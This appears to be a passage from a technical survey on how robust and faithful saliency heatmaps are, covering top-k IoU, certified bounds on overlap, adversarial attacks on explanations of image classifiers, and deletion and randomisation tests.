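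The measures may account for part of this trade-off. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, especially on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The larger blank areas raise SSIM, while the many scores close to zero worsen relative output stability because it uses percentage changes. Relative output stability also divides by the change in the network's output, which adversarial training tries to keep small, so it can get worse even if the map changes no more than before. Sparsity doesn't explain everything, since smoothing raised SSIM most on ImageNette, where the maps became only slightly sparser.

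Top-k IoU would avoid the division by tiny scores and the credit for blank areas, but Bhusal and colleagues didn't compute it or run an explanation attack. Their mathematical argument doesn't fill the gap. For a network with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, they show that the change in a gradient map is at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|,$$

so less curvature means a smaller change. But this is the same one-unit model as Ghorbani and colleagues', in which the pixels keep their ranking by absolute value unless the gradient vanishes.

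Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate simple gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings compare how clear and convincing the maps from differently trained networks looked. They don't measure stability, because the students did not rate maps from before and after a perturbation.

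## Guaranteed lower bounds on the overlap

An attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case overlap. A certificate gives a lower limit, a value below which no perturbation within the stated budget can push the overlap. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, define the worst case $R^*$ as the smallest number of shared top-k positions over all allowed perturbations. Computing $R^*$ exactly is probably infeasible for modern networks, but the two limits bracket it:

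$$R_{\text{certificate}} \le R^* \le R_{\text{attack}}.$$

Suppose k is 100, a certificate guarantees at least 60 shared positions, and the best attack found leaves 70. The worst-case IoU then lies between 60/140 = 0.43 and 70/130 = 0.54. Both bounds must refer to the same image, attribution map and kind of perturbation budget. Many certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest change to any one value, so the attack must be run under a Euclidean limit too.

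### The score-gap argument

The simplest guarantee needs only the sorted scores and a number d, the most that any score can move within the budget. Let $s_{[k]}$ be the score at rank k. One score can fall by d while another rises by d, so the top-k set stays the same if

$$s_{[k]} - s_{[k+1]} > 2d.$$

A similar argument covers partial overlap. To leave fewer than i shared positions, an attacker has to remove at least one of the top i and bring in at least k − i + 1 positions from outside the top k. The lowest-ranked of these new positions must come from rank 2k − i + 1 or below. If the gap between ranks i and 2k − i + 1 exceeds 2d, at least i of the original positions remain in the top k.

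In the clean 4 by 4 map used earlier, the highest scores are 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.11, followed by 0.06 and three scores of 0.05. For k = 4, the guarantees are:

| Largest movement d | Positions guaranteed to survive | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The attack in that example moved one score by 0.10, from 0.03 to 0.13. The argument gives no guarantee for a change that large, yet three of the four positions stayed in the top-k set. The guarantee is based on the worst case, where every score moves by the full d in the most damaging direction, and this rarely happens.

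The difficult part is finding a d that holds for every perturbation in the budget. A neural network's gradient can change abruptly, so the true d may be very large. Researchers either replace the map with one that can't change quickly or calculate limits on the network's internal values.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Levine and colleagues use a map called Sparsified SmoothGrad, which they compute as follows:

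1. Make 8,192 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute the absolute gradient map of every copy.
3. In each map, set a fixed fraction of the positions, those with the highest scores, to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. Average the maps.

A position's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top fraction. Moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but if the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide. The share therefore can't change much, whatever the network does. If the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ρ, a position with share z stays ahead of every position whose share is no higher than

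$$L(z) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in the score-gap argument, because one share may fall while the other rises.

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, a position with a share of 0.90 stays ahead of every position with a share of 0.84 or below, assuming the shares are known exactly. If they are estimated from 8,192 copies, sampling error lowers the 0.84 to 0.76. With 50 copies, a common setting for SmoothGrad, the shares would have to differ by at least 0.79, which makes the guarantee useless.

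The certified overlap is the largest i for which the position at rank i is safe from the one at rank 2k − i. This condition is one rank stricter than the proof requires, but that makes no practical difference here because k is about 30,000.

Step 3 is essential. When Levine and colleagues averaged the gradient maps without it, the guarantees were practically useless. For a version that squares the gradients, the best certified overlap was 0.00023 times k.

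The experiment used 64 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, with k set to 20 percent and ρ to 0.03 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The paper plots the certified overlaps as curves and doesn't list the values. Each curve shows a level that 60 percent of the images reached, so the other 40 percent had weaker guarantees.

The budget of 0.03 is tiny. Values in an ordinary image file change in steps of 1/255, so a perturbation of that length can change at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one step each. Ghorbani and colleagues' budget of 8 allows perturbations about 400 times as long. Levine and colleagues describe their own certificate as apparently loose at the larger budgets they used for attacks on CIFAR-10.

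The guarantee also holds only with 95 percent probability. It applies to the overlap between the estimated map of the original image and the exact map of the perturbed image, which would take infinitely many noisy copies to compute. Users can only compare two estimated maps, which may overlap slightly less than guaranteed.

### Certificates for single pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) gives each pixel its own guarantee, since a certified overlap doesn't show which pixels are safe. The method adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image and marks the top K percent of pixels in each copy's map. A pixel is certified as important if it is in the top K percent in more than 75 percent of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside the top K percent equally often. The method abstains on the remaining pixels. It works with any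 attribution method because it uses only the finished maps.

The guarantee holds for perturbations up to a length of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10.$$

Within this radius, a certified pixel's share may fall from 75 percent, but not below 50 percent. "Certified important" therefore means that the pixel is in the top K percent in at least half of the noisy copies of any image within the radius.

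The pixel counts also lead to a guaranteed IoU. Take the region of pixels that reach the top K percent in most noisy copies. Before and after any allowed perturbation, this region contains all c certified important pixels and none of the certified unimportant ones. If the method abstains on u pixels, then

$$\text{IoU} \ge \frac{c}{c + u}.$$

With 6,000 certified important pixels and 8,000 abstentions, the IoU is at least 0.43. This is a threshold IoU because the region can change size.

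Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks with 100 images. They mainly measured stability by the percentage of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. At the level of input pixels, RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, had the highest percentage, followed by LRP. The percentage was close to zero for the other gradient-type methods, including Integrated Gradients.

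The percentage can mislead when K is small. In a map of random noise with K = 10, each pixel is outside the top group in about 90 percent of the copies. With enough copies, the method would certify all pixels as unimportant and report 100 percent, although no pixel is reliably important. The number of pixels certified as important is more informative.

Simple gradients computed at the last layer of ResNet-18 had a very high certification rate because they produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. The certification rate therefore needs a control, such as comparing the maps of unrelated images, which would reveal this problem.

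### A certificate for cosine similarity

Wang and Kong's 2024 certificate also applies to smoothed maps, but it bounds cosine similarity instead of top-k overlap. They average the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image. The perturbed image, at a distance of up to ε, has its own ball. If h is the smoothed map of the original, their lower bound is

$$\cos \ge \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}.$$

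M is the greatest length an unsmoothed map can have, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet with r = 3.5, the reported bound is 0.30 at ε = 0.5 and 0.20 at ε = 2.

A cosine bound this low does not guarantee any top-k overlap, since two maps can have a cosine of 0.999 and share neither of their top two features. The paper's "top-k" values are measurements from attacks on CIFAR-10, not guarantees. In those attacks, smoothing raised the value for Integrated Gradients from 0.47 to 0.53 on a normally trained network.

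The formula can't hold for every bounded attribution map either. At the dimensionality of ImageNet images, two balls of radius 3.5 centred on images 0.5 apart share almost no volume. Suppose the class score rises towards a ridge halfway between the two images and falls beyond it. The gradient then points one way in nearly all of the first ball and the opposite way in nearly all of the second, so the cosine between the smoothed gradient maps is close to −1. The formula gives a lower bound of about 0.45 because it covers only shifts at right angles to the map, and a backward shift lowers the cosine more. Wang and Kong attacked MNIST images 200,000 times for each setting without breaking the bound, but this doesn't prove that the bound always holds.

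### What smoothing costs

A smoothing-based certificate requires many maps per image. Anani and colleagues use 100, and Levine and colleagues use 8,192. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many noisy copies. Wang and Kong report a default of 100,000 samples and about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. That would require more than 6,600 maps per second on one graphics card, so they probably used fewer samples for the ImageNet bounds.

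More noise allows a larger budget, because Levine and colleagues' formula depends only on the ratio of ρ to σ. But noise also obscures the image, and the shares of different pixels become more similar. Beyond some noise level, the guaranteed overlap falls again.

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed map. If a hospital's software displays a plain gradient map, the certificate doesn't cover it, so the software would have to display the smoothed map instead. Whether that map describes the original network equally well is a question of faithfulness.

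### CORGI and class activation maps

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2020) presents CORGI, an algorithm that works on class activation maps (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, without smoothing. CAM requires a network whose last convolutional layer is followed by an averaging step and a single final layer. The map is the sum of the feature grids from that convolutional layer, each multiplied by its weight for the predicted class.

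If each pixel value can change by at most δ, CORGI calculates lower and upper limits for every cell of every feature grid, layer by layer, then combines these into limits on each cell's map score. Suppose a cell has values between 0.5 and 0.7 in a grid with weight 2, and between 0.1 and 0.3 in a grid with weight −1. Its map score is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If the smallest lower limit among the top k cells is at least as high as the largest upper limit among the others, the top-k set can't change. This is the score-gap argument with separate limits for each cell.

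A binary search finds the largest δ that passes this test. The published pseudocode moves the wrong end of the search interval and would always return the starting maximum, so anyone implementing it has to swap the two updates.

Gu and colleagues trained a small network on 48-by-48-pixel images of German traffic signs and set k to 15 out of 576 map cells. For one "no entry" sign, CORGI certified complete overlap, an IoU of 1, up to a budget of 0.0009. An attack with a budget of 0.002 replaced one of the 15 cells, so the true limit for this sign lies between the two. At 0.07, only three of the original 15 remained, an IoU of 0.11. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certified budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so no ordinary image file other than the original falls within it.

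Across 100 images from each of two classes, the median ratio of the smallest successful attack budget to the certified budget was 4.7 to 5.0, excluding nine images with much larger ratios. Both budgets grew with the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1, as expected from the score-gap argument. Gu and colleagues suggest choosing k where this gap is large, but choosing it separately for each image would always select the most favourable result.

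CORGI can also certify that the original top k stay within a larger group, the top $k_2$. At most $k_2 - k$ new entries can then appear in the top k, so the IoU is at least $(2k - k_2)/k_2$. For k = 15 and $k_2$ = 18, that is 12/18 = 0.67. This relaxed test certifies noticeably larger budgets at first, then levels off.

The method takes about a minute per image even on this small network, and its limits become too loose on large ones. Gu and colleagues didn't extend it to Grad-CAM.

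### R2ET: training for wider gaps

Training can improve both sides of the score-gap inequality by widening the gaps and reducing how fast the scores change. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents R2ET, which does both. This group is different from the Chen and colleagues who proposed the 2019 training defence.

Their measure, thickness, starts with one feature i in the top k and one feature j outside it. It averages the gap between their scores, $I_i - I_j$, along straight lines from the input to perturbed inputs nearby. The top-k thickness is the mean over all such pairs. Computing it during training would be slow, so R2ET uses the gaps at the original input and a penalty on the Hessian H, which measures how fast the gradient map changes:

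$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k} (I_i - I_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|\right].$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error, w stands for the network's weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two additions. These additions require two extra backward passes per training step, while the adversarial training methods cited for comparison search for a perturbation over about 40 iterations.

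The sum treats all pairs alike, which is a weakness. With k = 2 and scores of 0.50, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.11, raising the first score to 0.90 increases the sum but leaves the 0.01 gap at the boundary unchanged. The variant R2ET-mm uses only k pairs near the boundary.

The theory includes a certified radius. No pair can change order if the perturbation is shorter than

$$\min_{i,j} \frac{I_i - I_j}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|},$$

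where $H_i$ is the slope of feature i's score and the maximum covers all inputs in the neighbourhood. For a stable top-k set, only pairs across the boundary matter. The result holds for any network with smoothly changing gradients, however it was trained, and R2ET doesn't guarantee a radius of any particular size. It can't apply directly to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump.

Another theorem gives an upper limit on the number of steps that one attack algorithm needs, and the limit rises with the range of the gaps. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that wider gaps make attacks harder. But a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the attack takes longer, because the attack may succeed before reaching that limit.

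The experiments measure the top-k intersection under attack, which the paper calls precision@k. The table adds the uniform chance level.

| Data | Features | k | Chance | Normal training | Hessian penalty only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (tabular) | 18 | 8 | 44% | **83.0%** | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 16 | 8 | 50% | 84.2% | 82.6% | **92.0%** |
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 6% | 59.0% | 85.2% | **85.7%** |
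| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50 | 5% | 66.5% | **77.1%** | 75.0% |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 6,555 | 50 | 1% | 45.5% | 58.2% | **71.6%** |

On the two image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The wider gaps add little there but help much more on the brain networks. On Bank, full R2ET does worse than normal training, but a variant without the Hessian penalty reaches 100 percent. The paper's claim that R2ET is usually best is based on the highest score among four variants.

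Thickness itself seems useful. On COMPAS, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of attack steps before a top feature first lost its place, compared with 0.06 for the size of the Hessian.

### Certificates for language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) bounds a top-20 IoU from above and below for features inside language models. It studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that translate a model's internal activations into a short list of active features with readable labels. The perturbations replace words with synonyms.

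Replacing a single word lowered the IoU to 0.37 on average across GPT-2's layers. For an autoencoder at layer 6, the certificate could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would remain in the top 20, an IoU of 0.05 to 0.08. Much of the gap between these results may be due to the certification method, which covers every mixture of the synonyms' internal representations, including mixtures that match no actual sentence.

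Retraining the autoencoder reduced the certified limit on its error by about 90 percent but hardly raised the guaranteed overlap. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the language model, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the one-word replacements. Their test includes these cases, whereas an explanation attack on an image classifier would have to exclude any change to the input that alters the prediction.

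*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea to attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different tokens. Its certificate guarantees that the same k tokens receive the highest weights under every perturbation in a given set. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies a different intersection, between the features an attacker modified and those the explanation reports as important. A high value means the explanation reveals the attack, so it can't serve as a lower bound on the overlap between a clean and an attacked map.

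## Whether a stable heatmap is a faithful one

A high top-k IoU, or a certificate that guarantees one, shows that a heatmap hardly changes when the image does, but not that the highlighted pixels influenced the model's output. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar warn users of their benchmark that a perfectly stable method may highlight irrelevant features every time. Conversely, a heatmap can change completely between two nearly identical images and still correctly identify the pixels that influenced the output for each.

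### Maps that ignore the model

A heatmap can be stable without being faithful to the model. If a program draws the same bright spot in the middle of every image, no attack can change the map, so its top-k IoU is 1 at every attack budget and every k, even though the map contains no information about the model.

The control with unrelated images would detect this case, because the maps of two different photographs would also have an overlap of 1, leaving no room to score above chance. An edge filter, which marks places where the brightness changes sharply, would pass that control, because its map differs from one photograph to the next and hardly changes under a small perturbation. The map also often outlines the main object, but it would be the same whether the network was trained, untrained or absent.

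Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used maps like these as controls. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence when a marketplace rejects a photograph. On 184 images, they used versions of two measures from Yeh and colleagues (2019) to compare gradient-based maps with controls computed without the detector.

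The first, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map I within a perturbation budget:

$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|I(x+\delta) - I(x)\|.$$

Kuturin and colleagues replace the distance with 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two maps, and take the larger value from two noisy copies of the image. The second measure, infidelity, concerns faithfulness:

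$$\text{infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\Big(r^\top I(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-r)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

Here r is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the image, $r^\top I(x)$ is the drop in output that the map predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-r)$ is the actual drop. Lower values are better for both measures. The gradient map of a linear model scores 0 on each.

The controls had a sensitivity of 0.00, while the gradient-based maps had 0.91 to 1.09. Those higher values correspond to rank correlations between 0.09 and −0.09, so faint noise had made the rankings essentially arbitrary. The controls also had better infidelity, at about 1.1 to 1.2, compared with 1.22 for Grad-CAM++, 2.14 for Grad-CAM and 3.31 for Integrated Gradients. Kuturin and colleagues point out that the controls had zero sensitivity only because a constant map is trivially stable.

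The infidelity result is more surprising, since the measure should favour maps that reflect the model. This may be partly due to how the study scales the maps. Attribution methods use different units, so the study multiplies the scores by the single factor that best fits the actual drops in output. Suppose three changes of equal size lower the output by 2, 3 and 4. With the best factor, a constant map predicts a drop of 3 for each change, which gives a mean squared error of 0.67. If another map's scores add up to 1, −1 and 1 over the same three changes, its best factor is 1 and its error is 8.67. Every change in the study covered a fifth of the map's cells, so a control with positive scores could predict the average drop even if its scores were unrelated to which cells matter. Infidelity scores therefore need to be compared with a control just as much as stability scores do.

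### A correct map that flips

The function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows that a map can be correct without being stable. Two almost identical inputs give the same output:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | $x_1$ |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | $x_2$ |

The top-1 IoU between the two gradient maps is 0, even though both gradients are correct. At the first input, a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, while a tiny change in $x_2$ doesn't change it because $x_2$ is the smaller of the two. At the second input, the roles are reversed. Real networks can contain this function, since for positive inputs two ReLU units can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

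Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) also gives all the credit to the larger feature, so its attributions flip too. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. They are (0.505, 0.495) for the first input and (0.495, 0.505) for the second, which shows that the two features are nearly interchangeable. The cosine similarity between these two attribution vectors is 0.9998, but their top-1 IoU is 0, the same as for the complete reversal of the gradient, even though this swap is harmless.

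### A fragile network or a broken method

The max function illustrates a point that Ghorbani and colleagues make about their own attack, which is that if both maps are correct, the network is fragile and the explanation method isn't broken. They don't conclude that explanations are meaningless, just as attacks on predictions don't make neural networks useless. If the network is at fault, it is also what should be fixed, and they suggest training that limits its non-linearity or an input encoding that rounds pixel values to coarse levels.

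This defence does not apply to every method. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than simple gradients on the same network and photographs, so the choice of method accounts for some of the instability. LIME can give two different maps for the same unaltered image, and the network cannot have caused that difference.

Another reply is practical, and Ghorbani and colleagues' pathology example supports it. If two images look identical and the software calls both malignant, but their high scores are in different places, the doctor has no reason to trust either location, even if each map is correct for its exact pixel values.

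The max function has the same problem. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.99, but a user who learns only that $x_1$ was decisive would expect a large drop. The useful explanation is that either feature alone is enough to keep the output high, and neither gradient shows this.

The reply seems right for anyone who acts on a heatmap. They need an explanation that holds for all the images they couldn't tell apart, and top-k IoU under attack measures that. But an engineer looking for weak points in a network needs to see the flip, so a smoother map that concealed it would be misleading.

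### Attacks that change the prediction and keep the map

An attacker can also change the prediction while leaving the heatmap nearly unchanged. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents SingleADV, an attack that does this with one perturbation for a whole class of objects. For example, the network classifies photographs of dogs as geese, but their heatmaps remain close to the originals. The attack therefore defeats the safeguard of having a person check the heatmap for signs of manipulation.

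SingleADV was tested on four ImageNet networks with three attribution methods: CAM, simple gradients and MASK, which searches for the smallest area that the model needs for its prediction. On average, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of the test images, and the networks assigned the wrong class a mean confidence of 0.78. Although SingleADV is meant to target a single class, it also caused errors on about a third of the images from other classes.

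Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared the maps before and after the attack by computing the threshold IoU at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For CAM and simple gradients, it was above 0.6 at every threshold on all four networks. Such a score would be a good result for the map in a test of explanation attacks, but here it measures the attacker's success, because the network's decision changed and the map changed little. An evaluator who forgot to filter out pairs with a changed class would count this success as evidence of stability.

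The scores appear to cover all the test images, including the quarter on which the attack failed. If those images had an IoU of 0.9, a mean of 0.60 would imply only about 0.49 for the images whose predicted class changed. Separate figures for the two groups would show how well the heatmap is preserved when the attack succeeds.

MASK scored much lower. Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute this to its search procedure, in which a little noise can alter the result. MASK's instability makes the attack harder to conceal, but it would also cause false alarms on unaltered images.

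A map that stays the same under attack can still be faithful. CAM shows where the evidence for a class is, but not what it is. If the network predicts "goose" because of the perturbation on the dog's head, a map that still highlights the head is correct. An evaluator who has both the original and attacked images can check this by restoring the original pixels in the highlighted area only. The map had the right location if the prediction goes back to "dog", but it missed the cause if the prediction goes back only when the evaluator restores the rest of the image.

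### Redefining which inputs count as similar

In December 2025, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, took the distinction between network and method further. They argue that a robustness score should reveal the weaknesses of the attribution method and not those of the network. Usual tests fail at this, in their view, because two images that look alike to people may not be alike to the model. They therefore call an input x′ similar to x only if

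$$|S_y(x) - S_y(x')| \le a \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - x'\|_2 \le r,$$

where $S_y$ is the score of the predicted class before softmax, and a and r are fixed limits. Their robustness measure is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such inputs. To produce the inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. This is a pair of networks in which one creates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

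The experiments covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one barely trained classifier for each. An older sensitivity measure, which uses nearby training examples, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the barely trained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both, which supports the claim that it depends less on how well the network has learned its task.

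A similar output doesn't mean the model reached it in the same way. The two inputs to the max function have identical outputs and are only 0.014 apart, so they count as similar. The new measure would therefore count the flip against the gradient method, even though the flip comes from the function. Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing internal activations, which addresses this more directly.

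The limit on the output is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues show images generated with a = 5. If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score reduces its odds against any other class by a factor of about 150. The training formula as printed also penalizes drops smaller than a, which pushes images towards the limit or past it. The paper reports that the images stayed within the limit, so the formula may contain a misprint.

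A heatmap that is the same for every input would also get a perfect top-k IoU score, so Kiourti and colleagues report faithfulness separately. Their faithfulness results raise the question of whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

### Whether stability costs faithfulness

SmoothGrad was the second most robust method in Kiourti and colleagues' comparison but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and image × gradient had low robustness and higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity but don't claim to have shown one.

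The fidelity measure may explain part of the pattern. It picks random groups of pixels, sets them to a baseline value such as black, and correlates the drop in output with the group's total attribution score. Take the linear model $f(x) = 10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.01, 1). Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 1. Image × gradient gives exactly these two numbers, but the plain gradient is (10, 1), which ranks the features in the opposite order. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so it would score poorly on this test even if smoothing did no harm. Comparing SmoothGrad with plain gradients would be fairer, because they differ only in the smoothing.

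Averaging the max function's gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1.00). The smoothed map changes very little between the two inputs, although the top-1 IoU is still 0. It describes the slope at the exact input less accurately than the original gradient does, but it better describes how the function behaves nearby.

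With too much noise, that advantage disappears. At (1.00, 0.20), the first feature is much larger, and noise of 0.1 correctly gives it almost all the credit. Noise of 2 gives (0.61, 0.39), even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would not change the output. As the noise grows further, the map approaches a constant (0.50, 0.50) at every input. Too much smoothing therefore makes the map more stable but less faithful, though a moderate amount may reduce faithfulness only slightly. In Kuturin and colleagues' deletion tests, described below, SmoothGrad did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

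Robust training changes the network instead of the map. A linear model's gradient map is both perfectly stable and exactly right, so stability and faithfulness don't have to conflict. Making a network less curved may lower its accuracy, as in the training results above, while its maps remain faithful to the network that produced them, though not to the network it replaced. Kiourti and colleagues observe that such training targets the same attacks that researchers later use to test it, but they don't measure how faithful the maps of robustly trained networks are.

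Direct tests of the trade-off between stability and faithfulness therefore seem to be scarce. A test of smoothing would keep the network and attribution method fixed, vary the noise level, and report both the top-k IoU under attack and a deletion score at each level. A test of robust training would report both scores for each network.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, a few percent at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. For a faithful map, the output should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

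ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, compares two orders of deletion:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \Big( f(x_q^{\text{low}}) - f(x_q^{\text{high}}) \Big).$$

Here $x_q^{\text{low}}$ is the image without the lowest-scoring share q of its pixels, and $x_q^{\text{high}}$ is the image without the highest-scoring share. A noisy blend of the surrounding pixels fills the gaps, so that the model doesn't react to an obvious hole. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) set q to 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.

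One study tested whether worthless maps could score well on ROAD and competing metrics, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One of these maps had a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels. It did about as well as maps from real methods on Average Drop, a common metric that multiplies the image by the map and records the network's loss of confidence. This is unsurprising, because the multiplication only dims the picture. The map scored poorly on ROAD.

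Domeniconi and colleagues also built a dataset of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that contained no clue to the shape. ROAD scores correlated better than Average Drop scores with how closely a map matched the true shape. Matching the whole shape is an imperfect standard, since a network may need only one corner to recognise a triangle. The researchers recommend a combined measure, ARCC, which averages ROAD with two other scores. One of those two measures whether a map stays the same after the evaluator masks the image with it. That is a kind of stability, which top-k IoU already measures, so plain ROAD complements top-k IoU better than ARCC does.

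Kuturin and colleagues ran deletion tests on their final detector. The table shows how much more the detector's score dropped, on average, than it did with a random map. Bold marks values whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.

| Map | 200 edited photographs | 60 generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (blurs one patch at a time) | **+0.176** | **+0.113** |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** |
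| SmoothGrad | **+0.128** | **+0.069** |
| Integrated Gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | **−0.042** |
| Edge filter | +0.015 | −0.037 |
| Bright spot in the centre | +0.037 | **−0.058** |

The deletion test shows that both controls are unfaithful, since they did no better than a random map. Deletion and infidelity give conflicting results for Integrated Gradients, which clearly beats the random map on deletion but had the worst infidelity of the three gradient-based methods. Occlusion has an advantage in the deletion test because both remove pixels by blurring them.

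The result also depends on the model. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than the random one on that version. If the output barely responds to the image, deletion can't distinguish a good map from a bad one. The fill used for deleted pixels may matter too. On the earlier detector, switching from blur to a flat average colour changed some methods' results from negative to positive. But all the intervals included zero, so this may have been chance.

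### Testing both maps on both images

To interpret a low top-k IoU, the evaluator can delete the top pixels of both the clean and the attacked map from both images. Suppose the predicted probability falls by these amounts:

| | Clean map's top pixels | Attacked map's top pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attacked image, case 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
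| Attacked image, case 2 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In case 1, the model relies on different pixels after the attack, and each map correctly shows the pixels used for its own image. This is what Ghorbani and colleagues mean by a fragile network. In case 2, the model still relies on the same pixels, but the map for the attacked image highlights the wrong ones. The top-k IoU could be identical in both cases.

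A correctly computed gradient map can still fall into case 2, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input and deletion is a large change. Such a map doesn't show what the output depends on, though most users assume it does.

Deletion supports both gradients when it is applied to the max function with 0 as the replacement value. Removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.01, and removing the other has no effect. Insertion is more useful here because it shows that either feature alone brings the output to at least 0.99. Running both tests helps to detect features that can substitute for each other.

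### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the map for the same image. The top-k IoU between the old and new maps should be low, because a high IoU means the map doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The edge filter and the bright spot fail this check with an IoU of 1. A stability score can't reveal this failure, as suggested by Grad-CAM's COCO results, where the heads were probably random.

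Kuturin and colleagues use a milder variant that retrains only the detector's head on shuffled labels. They note that attention rollout would not change, because it uses only the attention weights of the layers below the head. Rollout was still the most stable method they measured and among the best in the deletion test. It probably identifies regions that matter to the detector, but it would produce the same map if the head's outputs were reversed. A moderator could use it to see which regions the detector attended to, but not whether a region counted for or against the photograph.

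Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap of random noise, generated anew each time, also passes, because any two such heatmaps overlap only by chance.

### Reading stability and faithfulness together

Kuturin and colleagues' results provide an example of each combination:

| | Beats a random map in the deletion test | Doesn't beat a random map |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Attention rollout: usable within the tested budget, if it also depends on the trained weights | Bright spot in the centre: worthless, whatever its IoU |
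| **Unstable** | Integrated Gradients: informative about one exact image, but the network may be fragile there | Grad-CAM: no reason to show it to a user |

The examples are only illustrations, because the stability and deletion figures come from separate runs. Attention rollout's rank correlation of more than 0.99 was measured under JPEG compression on only ten images, while the two gradient-based methods were tested with random noise. None of the three methods was tested against an explanation attack.

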